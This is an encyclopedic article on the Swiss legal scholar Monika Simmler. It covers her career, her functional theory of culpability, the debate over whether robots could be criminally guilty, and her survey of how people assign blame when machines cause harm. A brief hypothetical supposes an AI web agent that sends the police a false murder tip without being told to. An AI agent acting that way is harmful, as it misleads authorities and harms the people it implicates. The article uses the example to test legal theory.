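# Monika Simmler: Swiss scholar of criminal law and technology

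## Who is Monika Simmler, and how did she come to her professorship?

Monika Simmler (born 1990) is a Swiss legal scholar who works on criminal law and technology. Since 1 August 2025 she has been an associate professor of criminal law, criminal procedure and criminology at the University of St. Gallen (HSG). Much of her research is about whom a court should hold responsible when a person and a machine cause harm together, and whether it makes sense to blame the machine. She also studies the algorithms that Swiss police forces and prosecutors use, and whether Swiss law permits them.

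Her title covers criminal law, criminal procedure and criminology. Criminal law defines which conduct the state may punish and under what conditions. Lawyers in German-speaking countries divide it into a general part, with the rules that apply to every offence (intent, attempt, complicity), and a special part, with individual offences such as theft or homicide. Criminal procedure governs how police, prosecutors and courts investigate a suspected offence and reach a verdict. Criminology is an empirical discipline in which researchers measure crime, survey victims and study the effects of punishment.

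Nearly everything Simmler has written involves culpability (*Schuld*), a concept from the general part of criminal law. Culpability is the personal blameworthiness that the law requires before someone may be punished. A person can cause a death and still lack culpability, for instance because a severe mental illness kept them from understanding what they were doing. A closely related concept is attribution, the act by which a society or a court treats conduct as someone's own and holds them answerable for it. The University of St.Gallen's *Associate Professor Simmler* page lists the theory of criminal responsibility, the sociological foundations of criminal law and technology among her specialities, and empirical methods among her methods.

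### From Zurich to St. Gallen

Simmler completed her law degree at the University of Zurich in 2014 and her doctorate there in 2017, according to *Appointment* (2025), the University of St.Gallen's announcement of her present post. (*Simmler, Monika 1990-*, an entry in the Tübingen criminology library's KrimDok catalogue, dates the doctorate to 2018, but her own university consistently gives 2017.) She was in St. Gallen for part of that time, first as a research assistant to the criminologist Martin Killias. She then made research visits to Columbia University in New York, Oxford and Vienna.

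In 2018 she returned to St. Gallen as a postdoctoral researcher and began work towards the habilitation. Scholars in German-speaking countries earn this qualification after the doctorate, usually with a second major thesis, and it traditionally qualifies them for a professorship.

From 2019 to 2021 she also worked outside the university, at the public prosecutor's office of the canton of St. Gallen. Switzerland's cantons are its member states, and they run their own police forces and prosecution services. KrimDok lists her as a *juristische Mitarbeiterin*, a member of the legal staff, so she was not a prosecutor. She later studied the methods of this kind of office as a researcher.

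The university made Simmler an assistant professor in April 2021. She received her habilitation four years later, in spring 2025, although it traditionally comes before the first professorship. Her thesis was on the criminal responsibility of humans and machines. The habilitation also gave her the title of private lecturer, which carries the right to teach without a chair, and she became an associate professor that August. She also published a book on the same subject in 2025, *Strafrechtliche Verantwortung beim Zusammenwirken von Mensch und Maschine* ("Criminal responsibility when human and machine act together"). The field is fairly crowded. In a review of another work on artificial intelligence and criminal law doctrine, Spilgies (2026) listed Simmler's book in a footnote with five others published since 2021.

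Simmler has also held political office. In November 2019, the Social Democratic and Green group nominated her for the finance committee of the St. Gallen cantonal parliament (Kantonsrat St.Gallen, *Ersatzwahl in die Finanzkommission*, 2019). By June 2024 she was a sitting member, and her group, which now included the Green Liberals, nominated her again for 2024 to 2028 (Kantonsrat St.Gallen, *Wahl der Finanzkommission der Amtsdauer 2024/2028*, 2024).

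### The Competence Center and Nora Markwalder

When Simmler became an assistant professor, she also became co-director of the new Competence Center for Criminal Law and Criminology. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Competence Center for Criminal Law and Criminology* page, the center aims to bring together the university's research on criminal law and to promote exchange with people who work in law enforcement, the courts and prisons. She runs it with Nora Markwalder and Lukas Gschwend, who teaches legal history, the sociology of law and the law of prisons.

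Markwalder is the most important collaborator in Simmler's early work on machines. Markwalder's chair at St. Gallen covers the same three subjects as Simmler's, with an added emphasis on economic crime, but her training leans more towards criminology. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Nora Markwalder* profile, she studied law in Lausanne, then took a master's degree in criminal justice from Lausanne and Sam Houston State University in Texas (2007), earned a doctorate in Zurich (2012) and was admitted to the Zurich bar (2014). Her criminological research covers homicide and domestic violence, white-collar crime, and experiments on criminal procedure, according to the university's *Chair Markwalder* page. She also co-edits a commentary on Swiss administrative criminal law. Little of this concerns robots, so her work on them with Simmler is perhaps surprising.

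Ten practitioners sit on the center's research advisory board, according to the University of St.Gallen's *About Us* page. They include the commanders of the cantonal and city police, the chief public prosecutor, the chief juvenile prosecutor, the head of the office that carries out sentences, and the member of the cantonal government in charge of security and justice. A former federal judge and an attorney in private practice are also members.

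Contacts like these are useful to anyone who wants police officers and prosecutors to talk about their tools. Some of the center's advisers also lead the kind of bodies whose practice Simmler assesses, but her publications give little sign that this makes her gentler. In 2023, two years after the center opened, she co-wrote *Die Unrechtmässigkeit des Einsatzes automatisierter Gesichtserkennung im Strafverfahren* ("The Unlawfulness of Using Automated Facial Recognition in Criminal Proceedings").

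Much of the center's work is training. Since summer 2023 it has offered judges, police officers and prosecutors a four-day programme on conducting interrogations in cases of sexual offences. The center scheduled the seventh edition to start on 20 August 2026, and the University of St.Gallen's *Continuing Education* page lists Simmler among the speakers, along with Markwalder, two members of the St. Gallen prosecutor's office and a victim support worker. In January 2026 the center scheduled a course day on domestic violence and another on digital forensics for lawyers. Its conference on the digitalisation of criminal law and procedure reached its seventh edition in September 2025, according to the university. The center also holds public discussions called "Crime Talks". SQUARE's *Public events* page lists one in which Markwalder discusses the killing of women with the cantonal police commander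 and an official from the Zurich prison service.

### The Law & Tech Lab

Simmler's second institutional base dates from 2023, when she founded the Law & Tech Lab with colleagues from the law school. It is a group of six law professors who share an interest in technology, and Simmler is its specialist in criminal law. The other five, in the profiles that the University of St.Gallen publishes, come from quite different corners of the law:

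- Melinda Lohmann works on business and information law, with a long-standing interest in self-driving cars.
- Isabelle Wildhaber works on private and commercial law, including AI at the workplace and liability for AI.
- Miriam Buiten, a lawyer and economist, studies digital platforms and AI in the EU.
- Mariana Valente works on international economic law and served on a Brazilian Senate commission that drafted a proposal for regulating AI.
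- Thomas Burri works on international and European law and set up a 2023 competition in which teams applied the EU's draft AI Act to real products.

In her profile, Simmler lists her interests as responsibility in human-machine interaction, cybercrime, the use of AI in law enforcement and state surveillance. She also mentions a fellowship with a research group on cybercrime and forensic computing in Erlangen, Germany.

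The Lab's most visible joint product is a series of conferences in Zurich on how Switzerland should regulate AI. At the first, on 22 March 2024, Simmler gave the welcome with Lohmann and chaired the questions after the federal justice minister's keynote, according to the programme in the University of St.Gallen's *Regulierung von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Schweiz* (2024). In an interview the month before, the University of St.Gallen's *AI regulation* (2024), Wildhaber argued for separate rules in each sector instead of one general AI law, and Lohmann thought the EU's act went too far. Simmler did not take part in that interview, so it does not show whether she shares their views.

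The third conference took place on 27 March 2026. By then the Swiss government had decided against adopting the EU's act and planned to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, with a draft law due for consultation in early 2027. Simmler moderated the panel on facial recognition. *Regulating AI* (2026), an account by the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW), singles out this debate as unusually productive. Serdar Günal Rütsche of the Zurich cantonal police described terabytes of surveillance video that no human staff could watch, and insisted that every deployment of AI analysis had a legal basis. Rahel Estermann of the civil-liberties group Digital Society could accept a one-to-one check of a traveller's face at an airport. She considered matching one face against many people in a public space far more serious, and rejected live recognition there outright. Simmler herself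 had already argued in print that Swiss law gave the authorities no sufficient basis for using facial recognition in criminal proceedings.

### The work that is not about technology

Simmler's teaching suggests that her field is criminal law as a whole, not only its connection with technology. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Teaching* page, between autumn 2022 and autumn 2025 she taught the introduction to criminal law, courses on the general and special parts, advanced criminal procedure, juvenile criminal law (the separate rules for young offenders), and a practical course in which students work in the St. Gallen courts. Only one course in those years, "Crime and Law Enforcement in the Digital Age" in spring 2024, had technology in its title. She has also published textbooks for the basic curriculum.

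Her research outside technology is mostly criminological. One study covers how often police officers become victims, who the offenders are and what situational factors might explain the violence. Another compares the punitive attitudes of judges and law students to help explain why similar cases end in different sentences. In a third publication, she returns to theory, following the US debate over *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" that an offence normally requires, and examining what is political about the principle that there should be no punishment without culpability. All three are in the KrimDok catalogue, where the keywords for her work also include asylum seekers, prison staff and terrorism.

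With Markwalder she has led an empirical study of how the authorities manage potentially dangerous individuals, which the University of St.Gallen lists among the center's research. The university's *Monika Simmler* profile places the study in Swiss policing. It concerns what the police may do about someone they believe could turn violent, before any such crime has happened. The study shows that her two kinds of work can overlap, because police forces have used software to spot dangerous people. That use of algorithms is one subject of her larger project "Smart Criminal Justice", which won one of the university's Impact Awards in 2025.

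The balance of her publications has nonetheless shifted towards technology. The University of St.Gallen's list of her publications had 67 entries as of 2024. The articles with abstracts at the top of the list, from 2022 onwards, all concern technology: human-machine interaction, open-source investigations on the internet, facial recognition, and algorithms in criminal justice.

### When technology came in

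The shift began before Simmler's professorship, and even before her postdoctoral years. *Roboter in der Verantwortung?* ("Robots held responsible?"), a 28-page article by Simmler and Markwalder (2017), appeared in the *Zeitschrift für die gesamte Strafrechtswissenschaft*, a German journal of criminal law scholarship. It was in the first issue of that year's volume, so the two had probably written most of it in 2016. Simmler signed it with her master's title, as "Monika Simmler, MLaw", while her co-author signed as "Professor Dr. Nora Markwalder".

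That detail shows that Simmler was already thinking about robots while writing her doctorate on culpability, and that she hoped they would help her with the same problem. The article's subtitle refers to a new round in the debate over the functional concept of culpability, the view that blame is shaped by what punishment does for society and not by a free will that nobody can prove. *Guilty Robots?*, which she wrote in English with Markwalder, took up the subject for an international readership, this time pairing culpability in the title with legal personhood, the status of being able to bear rights and duties in law.

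## What makes a person guilty, and could a robot be guilty?

Simmler's work on robots is based on a theory of culpability that she developed in her doctoral thesis. Simmler (2018), in *Normstabilisierung und Schuldvorwurf* ("Placing Blame and the Stabilization of Norms"), asked what criminal law gains by blaming people, and whether it could punish them just as well without blame. Martin Killias, for whom she had worked in St. Gallen, supervised the thesis. The Zurich law faculty accepted it with distinction in November 2017, and it came out in March 2018 as an open-access book of about 530 pages.

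### Why criminal law blames people

In 1952, Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave the traditional reproach of culpability its classic form, that the offender chose to do wrong although they could have chosen to obey the law. In practice, courts assume that an adult had this freedom of choice and check for exceptions. The offender may have been unable to understand that the act was wrong or to act on that understanding, or may have been in a situation so extreme that nobody could reasonably expect them to obey. This works well enough in a courtroom, but the theory is open to challenge because nobody can prove after the event that a particular person could have chosen differently.

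From the 1970s onwards, two German theorists of criminal law, Claus Roxin and Günther Jakobs, tried to define culpability by the purpose of punishment. Roxin let the purposes of punishment influence the concept but still wanted culpability to limit what the state may do to an offender. For Jakobs, the purpose of punishment alone gives culpability its content, and to call someone culpable is to pick out the person society will punish to reaffirm the rule. Simmler takes a good deal from Jakobs and also draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose systems theory provides her account of what law does.

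Luhmann's account depends on a distinction between two kinds of expectation. If a commuter's bus keeps arriving ten minutes late, she stops expecting it on time and leaves home later. This expectation is cognitive, meaning that she corrects it when it fails. If someone steals her bicycle, she may buy a better lock, but she still expects people not to take her things and thinks the thief was in the wrong. This expectation is normative, meaning that she keeps it even after someone has disappointed it. On this view, law cannot guarantee that people will behave, but it can assure everyone else that they are right to keep expecting it.

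If the authorities ignored every theft, the commuter's expectation would presumably fade eventually. They prevent this by punishing the thief, which contradicts him in public. German theorists call the effect positive general prevention. It is "general" because it concerns the whole population, not only the offender, and "positive" because it works by strengthening people's commitment to the rule rather than by frightening them.

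Simmler also examined whether blame is necessary, since a state could reaffirm its rules by punishing every harmful act regardless of fault. She tested this possibility on strict liability, a doctrine of English-speaking legal systems that lets a court convict without proof of fault, or with less proof than usual. She classified its many variants and judged them dysfunctional and potentially dangerous to the stability of criminal law itself. Her main finding, according to the summary of *Normstabilisierung und Schuldvorwurf*, is that only culpability can fit punishment to what is needed to stabilise norms.

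If a driver kills a pedestrian during a sudden, unforeseeable seizure, people attribute the death to the illness. Nobody comes to doubt the rule against killing, so punishment isn't needed to restore confidence in it. A driver who aimed at the pedestrian has challenged the rule, and people will expect a response. Blame is how people tell these cases apart, so for Simmler the principle that there should be no punishment without culpability is a social necessity as well as a demand of justice.

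Simmler separates two projects that are often called "functional". One describes how people in fact assign blame and what this does for society. The other rebuilds legal doctrine around the results. She presents her analysis as descriptive, but she also concludes that blame *ought* to follow the function of criminal law, which is a much bigger claim. A familiar worry about theories like this is that a court could stabilise a norm by convicting an innocent person whom everyone believes to be guilty. Her view of strict liability partly answers this, since she thinks punishment without fault damages the system. But that damage presumably depends on people noticing the absence of fault, which they wouldn't do if they all believed the person was guilty.

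### Four ways for a robot to cause harm

If blame depends on what people expect of one another, the question is whether they could ever expect something of a machine in the same way. Simmler and Markwalder took this up in "Guilty Robots?" (2018), a revised translation of their 2017 German article. They define a robot as an intelligent machine that can learn and that extends human abilities. The definition includes software agents but excludes automated systems that follow a fully determined path. They are most interested in social robots, which interact with people emotionally, because they expect these to shape the public's idea of what a robot is.

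They distinguish four situations:

- Someone programs a robot to commit a crime. The robot is a tool, and the person behind it is responsible under existing law.
- A robot causes harm because of faulty programming. They think that this is probably the most common case. The outcome depends on whether the programmer or the company took enough care, and so on how much risk society will accept. If it accepts none, developers who want to avoid charges of negligence will have to abandon their projects.
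- A robot causes harm in a moral dilemma, as when a self-driving car runs over one child to save two others. Whoever programmed the car this way acted intentionally, and the question is what defence they can raise.
- A learning robot develops a momentum of its own and does something that nobody can trace to a single act of programming.

The article is about robots with their own momentum. Its fairly modest examples are a social media bot that defames someone and a trading algorithm that breaks financial market law. Simmler and Markwalder admit that everything such a system does still has causes, but they point out that the same may be true of people. When we cannot trace the causes of a human action in detail, we treat it as the person's own.

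### Freedom and personhood as things people attribute

On the traditional view, a robot cannot be guilty, because culpability requires free will, which robots lack and no technical progress could give them. Simmler and Markwalder reply that the same problem arises with human beings, because science cannot prove that they have free will either. They still regard free will as real, but as a social fact, in the sense that people attribute it to one another and act accordingly. People are also "generous" in attributing it, and seldom excuse one another on the ground that the laws of nature determine everything. Simmler and Markwalder argue that if robots become complex enough, people will eventually attribute free will to them just as generously.

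This last step is a prediction, and the article offers little evidence for it. Its main evidence is a British experiment from 2016 which, in the authors' reading, showed that people avoided lying to a humanoid robot so as not to hurt its feelings. But people can be considerate towards something without holding it to a rule, as many are towards cats, which they would never think guilty of anything.

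The argument about personhood is similar. In criminal law, a person is whoever the law addresses with rights and duties. The authors define this more technically as a bundle of expectations that observers attach to one identity. Following Jakobs, they add that others must be able to orient their own behaviour by this person. They cite companies as proof that a person need not be human. Most Western legal systems punish companies, with Germany as an important exception. Customers and employees have normative expectations of a company, which it can disappoint.

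### When a robot's offence would call for punishment

Simmler and Markwalder wrote that robots did not meet this standard at the time: "Given the current state of technology, we would certainly not declare a robot guilty." In *What happens if a chatbot instigates a murder?*, a Horizons magazine article about their work, Markwalder explained that Swiss law treats clever machines as things and that most people would find it absurd to punish one.

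For a robot to be guilty, it is mostly the people around it who would have to change. They would have to see it as a participant in social life and expect it to obey the law because it is the law. When it broke a rule, they would have to read this as disregard for the rule, not as a malfunction, and insist on their expectation, whereas today they would simply stop relying on the machine. There would also have to be no other way to settle the conflict, such as attributing the harm to outside circumstances. Only then would leaving the robot unpunished weaken the norm. Even then, the authors would still require a guilty mind, though judges would attribute it from outward signs, as the authors think judges already do with human defendants. The article is consistent with the thesis in this respect, because neither allows strict liability.

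A case that is not in the article shows how demanding these conditions are. Suppose an AI agent browsing the web on a user's behalf sends the police a false tip about an unsolved murder. If the user told it to do so, the agent was a tool and the user is responsible. If the developer left out an obvious safeguard, it is a case of faulty programming. If the user asked for something harmless, the developer took reasonable care, and nobody can reconstruct the steps that led the agent to the tip, the case belongs with those of robots that develop their own momentum.

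Even so, the agent would not be guilty by Simmler and Markwalder's test. The police would want to know who was running it, and the developer would change the system or restrict its access. Everyone involved would learn from the disappointment, as the commuter did with her bus. Hardly anyone would feel that the agent had defied the rule against misleading the police, or that the rule would weaken if the agent went unpunished.

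### Three routes for legal theory

Simmler and Markwalder see three ways for the theory of criminal law to respond. One is to hold on to free will and reserve personhood for humans. Robots would then never be responsible for anything, and prosecutors would have to concentrate on programmers and operators. Simmler and Markwalder think this defends an ideal that is becoming less and less stable.

The law could also keep applying culpability functionally, whether or not lawyers admit it. The authors think this is the most realistic course. It would make a guilty robot possible if society changed in the ways described above.

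The most radical option is to give up the traditional reproach of culpability, along with its appeal to free will, and look for something else that serves the same function. They borrow this idea from the legal scholar Hörnle, whose 2013 book argued for punishment without such a reproach. They call it the hardest route but the most promising in the long run.

That preference is surprising because Simmler had just written a thesis arguing that punishment requires culpability. The two positions are probably compatible. The thesis defends the sorting that blame performs, and the article calls for a replacement that would still stabilise norms without becoming strict liability. But the article doesn't describe the replacement, and until someone does, it is hard to judge whether it would differ from culpability in more than name.

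### Self-awareness and conscience

The article's main opponents are the criminal law professors Sabine Gleß of Basel and Thomas Weigend of Cologne. In *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht* ("Intelligent agents and criminal law") (2014), they denied that the machines of the time could be persons. They argued that a robot may learn and surprise its makers, but it is not aware of its own freedom and cannot understand itself as having rights and duties.

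They accept, much as Simmler and Markwalder do, that culpability is a matter of expectations and attributions, and they don't rely on free will alone. But they add that society would put the usefulness of criminal law at risk if it attributed culpability to just anything. They think a culpable being must at least be able to judge its own past decisions by an ethical standard or, in everyday language, have a good or bad conscience. Nobody can hold a moral conversation with a being that lacks this ability. The state may protect the public from it, as from a wild animal, but should not punish it.

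Simmler and Markwalder reply that consciousness and self-reflection are attributions too. A court sees only a defendant's behaviour and infers the inner life from it, so individual capacities matter only as far as others can recognise them. This describes courts fairly but doesn't settle the matter, because inferring something from behaviour normally implies that it exists and that one can be wrong about it. Gleß and Weigend mention the Eliza effect, people's unconscious habit of reading human motives into a program. Simmler and Markwalder answer that people misunderstand each other as well. But people can only misunderstand each other if there is a fact to get wrong, and Simmler and Markwalder's theory is supposed to do without such facts.

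Gleß and Weigend recount that in 1474 a court in Basel tried a rooster for laying an egg from which a basilisk was supposed to hatch, and had it put to death. Historians disagree about why courts held such trials. But if people in Basel did hold the bird to a rule, and if culpability is what a society attributes in order to keep its rules credible, it is not obvious why the rooster was innocent. Simmler and Markwalder could accept this as a description of 1474, since they think the concept of a person changes from one society to the next. Most readers will want to say that the court made a mistake, but the functional theory gives them little basis for saying so.

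The two sides disagree less about the future. Gleß and Weigend imagine a delivery drone that collects penalty points for flying low over hospitals and learns to avoid the penalties. They write that blaming the drone might make sense if such a scoring system did for it what conscience does for a human being. They thought this was still a long way off.

### Must an offender feel the punishment?

Simmler and Markwalder report the legal scholar Wohlers's argument that punishment makes sense only for someone who can experience it as a personal evil. Gleß and Weigend agree. A robot owns nothing, so its operator would end up paying any fine. Scrapping the robot might look like a death penalty to an onlooker, but it would mean nothing to a machine with no will to survive.

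Simmler and Markwalder have two replies. A company doesn't feel its punishment either, yet many countries punish companies. And if punishment works mainly as a symbol, its audience is the public. Criminologists have argued for decades about whether punishment deters the individual offender. Simmler and Markwalder say that if the legitimacy of punishment depended on the answer, the present system would already be paralysed.

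The second reply is stronger, although the authors don't fully trust it themselves. They say a fine would need to have consequences for the robot, perhaps because future robots will earn money and be able to lose it. Horizons likewise reports that they are looking for a penalty that "hurts the machine", such as a cut in its computing capacity. These effects on the robot wouldn't matter if punishment were purely a message to the public.

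In *Forms of Robot Liability*, Weigend later called the article "probably the most sophisticated argument to date" for the criminal responsibility of robots, but criticized its comparison with companies. Weigend argues that because managers make a company's decisions, it can be deterred, compensate victims and change its behavior. A robot can do none of this, although engineers can retrain it. Weigend also considers corporate punishment a product of pragmatism more than of consistent theory, and so a weak basis for anything else. Weigend would rather explore the liability of companies for harm done by the robots they use.

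Weigend concedes that the argument about the future "can hardly be disproved", though that may not be a point in its favour. Weigend also cites research by Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), who found fairly wide public support for punishing AI systems, even among people who knew that the usual purposes of punishment would not be met. This support could be an early sign of the change that Simmler and Markwalder describe, or it could just be anger at a machine.

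### Could a statute make robots persons?

Susanne Beck, a professor of criminal law in Hanover, has discussed a new legal status, the electronic person. In one version, manufacturers, owners and operators would pay into a fund for each robot, and victims would claim against it. According to Simmler and Markwalder, Beck has also suggested such a status for criminal law because robots differ from humans and need their own rules.

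They think the idea may suit civil law, where the aim is to pay for damage and a fund is enough. But in criminal law, punishment reassures people only if they already regard the punished party as a person. Parliament could create a legal status to recognise a change in people's attitudes, but could not cause the change by doing so. They add that this indirect approach makes sense mainly in Germany, where criminal law applies only to humans. Countries that punish companies have already had to extend criminal law to non-human offenders.

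This reply follows directly from their theory and is convincing if one accepts the theory. Beck is also less troubled than they are that nobody might be punished. In Horizons, Beck compares robots to road traffic and nuclear power, whose dangers society tolerates because it considers them useful enough. A society that decides to use AI must accept that something can go wrong. If that is right, there may be no need to find someone guilty when it does.

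### Does the theory assume what it should prove?

The most recent objection comes from *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck* (Spilgies 2026), a critical review of Quarck's dissertation. Quarck wants to make advanced AI criminally liable, arguing that trust in the law will erode if harmful AI goes unpunished. Spilgies objects that this assumes what Quarck needs to show. The same argument would "prove" that the state must punish small children. An unpunished act damages a norm only if people already see whoever did it as capable of challenging the norm. Spilgies says that functional theories of culpability make the same mistake, because they derive blame from a need to punish that can arise only once there is someone to blame.

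This charge mostly does not apply to Simmler and Markwalder. They say that society would need to punish robots if people came to treat them as persons, and that people had not yet done so. Spilgies insists on this order too, and ends up close to their position. He quotes with approval the view that robots cannot be culpable until people regard them as an *alter ego*, another self.

The objection is stronger against the general theory that they take from Jakobs. They write that personhood gets its meaning only from the purpose of punishment, and also that punishment achieves its purpose only if people already see the offender as a person. Together, these claims are nearly circular. The way to avoid the circle is to find out empirically whom people regard as a person before asking what punishment would achieve. Simmler later asked the public whom they blame. By 2025 she had also published the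 book that Spilgies lists among those rejecting criminal liability for AI itself.

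## Who is blamed when people and machines act together?

If a court cannot blame the machine, it has to look at the people and companies around it. Much of Simmler's later work on machines is about how courts should do this. In the encyclopedia entry *Automation*, Simmler (2022) describes automation as the delegation of action. A machine takes over all or part of a task that a person used to do, and the more it takes over, the less control the person keeps. Criminal liability normally starts from something a person did, so when a machine carries out the task, lawyers have to decide whose act it was.

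In most accidents nobody intended the harm, so prosecutors have to prove negligence. Roughly, they must show that a particular person neglected a duty of care and could have foreseen and avoided what happened. This is difficult when dozens of people have designed, sold, installed and supervised a system, and harder when the system keeps learning after delivery, because its makers may have been unable to foresee what it would do. It is also not always clear how much care the law requires from the first people to use a machine.

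In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for a harm for which it seems nobody can fairly be blamed. But people might instead blame someone further back, such as the programmer or the company that bought the machine, which Simmler calls a responsibility shift. They might also decide that nobody deserves punishment and leave the matter to the civil courts. In that case nothing is missing, so "gap" is arguably the wrong word.

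### How much the machine does, and how independently

To find out whom people blame, one first needs a way of describing what the machine did. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, proposed one for lawyers and managers without technical training. Ruth Frischknecht was a colleague at St. Gallen's institute for systemic management and public governance. They found that some researchers asked how much of a task a machine takes over, while others asked how independent the machine is, and that the two questions often got mixed up. They call the first automation and the second technical autonomy, and divide each into five levels:

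| Level | Automation | Technical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine suggests options and a person decides. | The same input always gives the same output, and people can trace every step. |
| 2 | The machine picks an option and acts if a person approves. | The output is still fixed, but people cannot fully trace how the machine reaches it. |
| 3 | The machine acts unless a person vetoes. | The same input can give different outputs, for instance because of a built-in element of chance. |
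| 4 | The machine acts and then informs a person. | The machine also learns from its own data. |
| 5 | The machine acts without informing anyone. | The machine also draws on outside sources, such as an internet database. |

Automation and autonomy are independent. A self-driving car that needs no human intervention is at the top of the automation scale, but it may follow fixed rules and never learn, which makes it low in autonomy. The distinction matters for responsibility because more automation leaves people with less control over what happens, and more autonomy makes it harder for them to explain what happened.

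The autonomy scale is the less convincing of the two. It depends on four yes-or-no questions: whether people can trace the steps, whether the output is fixed, whether the system learns, and whether it can take in new kinds of input. Four questions allow sixteen combinations, but the scale has only five levels. For example, a language model that searches the web but stops learning after training can take in new kinds of input without learning from them, so it has no obvious level. Simmler and Frischknecht admit that they simplified to keep the scheme practical. They care less about the number of levels than about treating both properties as matters of degree.

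They also suggested that researchers test whether the levels affect punishment. By then, Simmler had already collected data on a closely related question.

### Sixteen versions of four accidents

Simmler's *Responsibility gap or responsibility shift?* (2024) reports the results of a paper questionnaire that students at a Swiss university filled in during lectures in December 2018. She used a factorial survey, in which the researcher writes short stories (vignettes) and varies chosen details while keeping the rest the same. If people who read different versions answer differently, the changed details are the likely reason. This is usually more informative than asking people directly what they think about automation, because most of them have probably never considered it.

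Simmler wrote four cases, in all of which nobody intended any harm:

- A train derails, killing five people and injuring fifteen.
- A badly parked car blocks a fire exit and delays the firefighters. Two people are injured and the damage to property is greater than it would have been.
- A hospital misjudges how urgently a pregnant woman needs treatment, and she dies.
- A customer receives an insult in a telecom company's service chat.

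Each case had four versions, which were simpler than the levels in the taxonomy. In the first version of the railway case, an inattentive driver causes the accident, and technology plays no part. In the second, an autopilot reacts wrongly to a switch on the track, and the driver, who should have been monitoring it, steps in too late. In the third, the autopilot reacts wrongly because of a programming error, and the driver has no way to intervene. The fourth is like the third, except that the autopilot has developed itself further using data it collected.

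The students were in four groups of about 200. Every group read one version of each of the four accidents, with each accident at a different level. The students then ticked everyone they considered criminally responsible. The choices included the person on the spot, the organisation using the system, the programmer, the software company, the machine and "nobody".

Of the 816 students who received the questionnaire, 799 completed it. Their average age was 20, almost half studied business administration, and about a third had attended a course in criminal law. They were not representative of the Swiss population, and Simmler doesn't present them as such. A uniform group makes the effect of the versions easier to see, but it is weaker evidence of how often the public would blame a programmer.

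### Whom the students blamed

The share of students who held the machine's user responsible fell from 80.5% at the second level, where the machine only assisted, to 26.8% at the third, where it was in control. With an assisting machine, most students still blamed the user, but many also blamed someone else. The average number of culprits rose from 1.12 without a machine to 1.63 with an assisting one, then fell slightly to 1.48 and 1.41 at higher levels. The correlation between level and number of culprits was statistically significant but weak (r = 0.107), and it summarizes the pattern poorly because the number first rises and then falls.

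Much of the blame moved to organisations. When a person acted without a machine, 22.1% of the students blamed the employer, but when a learning machine was in control, 40.9% blamed the organisation using it. At the third level, 48.4% blamed the software company. In the railway case with the learning autopilot, 72.9% of the answers named at least one organisation.

These figures probably overstate the effect of automation. In the second version of the railway case, the driver could have prevented the accident and failed to. In the third, the driver could do nothing, and the story includes a programming error. Because the source of the mistake changed along with the level of automation, the students may have been reacting to the mistake. A version in which a highly automated train derails without any programming error would help separate the two effects. Perhaps more surprisingly, a quarter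 of the students still blamed a person who no longer had direct control.

Comparing the third and fourth levels is a cleaner test, because the main difference is that the machine can learn. Simmler had expected this to strengthen the shift of blame away from the user, but it did not. The share of students blaming the programmer fell from 23% to 14.4%, and the share blaming the software company fell from 48.4% to 43.7%. Students blamed users and the organisations deploying the machine slightly more often.

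Simmler concludes that learning machines made the attribution of blame more arbitrary, and wonders whether the task overwhelmed some of the students. This is a fairly strong reading of the data, because the students ticked boxes without giving reasons and the survey did not measure arbitrariness directly. It also seems sensible to blame programmers less for a system that kept changing after they had finished with it, an explanation Simmler mentions too.

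Hardly anyone blamed the machine. The share who did was highest at the third level, at 7.2%, and the machine's ability to learn made no significant difference. Students who had attended a criminal law course were less likely to blame the machine at two of the levels.

### Is there a gap after all?

Simmler writes in the abstract that the respondents saw no discernible responsibility gaps. Only 12.2% of the students blamed nobody at the fourth level, against 6.2% to 10.1% at the others. They were most likely to blame nobody in the case of the insulting chatbot. Probably nobody would be criminally liable in that case under Swiss law either, since an insult is an offence only if it is intentional.

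This is good evidence that these students looked for someone to blame and usually found someone. But Matthias worried that nobody could *fairly* take the blame, and a survey showing that people blame someone anyway cannot settle whether he was right. Simmler herself thinks a gap may remain between people's desire for punishment and what the law allows, which the philosopher John Danaher had called a retribution gap. She also warns that attitudes to technology may have changed since the students answered in 2018, almost four years before ChatGPT appeared.

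They also blamed parties whose stories contained no obvious mistake. Simmler observes that they seemed not to mind strict liability. This is awkward for her because she had judged strict liability a danger to criminal law in her doctoral thesis. If the public is willing to punish a company that did nothing wrong, the danger may be smaller than she thought.

She also suggests that the students may have assumed someone at the software company had made a mistake, which is often a reasonable guess when software fails. Or they may have confused punishment with compensation, which a company can owe under civil law without being blameworthy. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the students were not asked what each party had done wrong. They were also not asked how severe the punishment should be. They only had to tick a box next to "software company", whereas a court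 would have to identify an offence, prove it and justify a sentence.

### When Swiss law punishes a company

The students' readiness to blame companies is especially striking because, as Simmler notes, corporate criminal liability plays a very small role in Switzerland. Article 102 of the Swiss Criminal Code allows courts to fine a company up to five million francs, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

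The general rule covers any felony or misdemeanour committed in a company in the course of its business. The court can attribute the offence to the company only if poor organisation makes it impossible to identify the individual responsible. A stricter rule applies to a short list of offences, including money laundering, the financing of terrorism and several kinds of bribery. For these, the court can punish a company that failed to take all reasonable organisational measures to prevent the offence, whether or not an individual is also convicted. None of Simmler's four cases involves an offence on the list, so only the general rule could apply.

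Suppose a railway installs a faulty update to its autopilot and a train derails, killing passengers. If the records show that a particular engineer carelessly skipped a required test, prosecutors can charge the engineer with negligent homicide, and the general rule does not apply to the railway. If someone skipped the test but the records are too poor to show who, the court can fine the railway. If the records are complete and show that everyone took proper care, there is no offence, so the railway is not punished either.

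Article 102 therefore closes the responsibility gap that a company creates by being badly organised. It does not close the gap that Matthias described, where the company is well run and the machine does something nobody could have foreseen. It also fits badly with the students' habit of naming several culprits. Under the general rule, the company is held liable in place of a culprit nobody can identify, so the rule does not provide for blaming both the railway and one of its employees for the same mistake, as some students did.

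Simmler expects that corporate liability could become more important, but warns against making it strict. Prosecutors would have to say which expectation the company had failed to meet, because otherwise the punishment would not reaffirm any norm. Similarly, she argues that lawmakers and courts may need to adapt the duty of care in negligence for highly automated systems, but if they stretch it to cover every malfunction, they will be punishing people for bad luck. She thinks they should close responsibility gaps where necessary, and that the public's wish to see someone punished is not enough to make this necessary.

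### The 2025 book and the guilty robot

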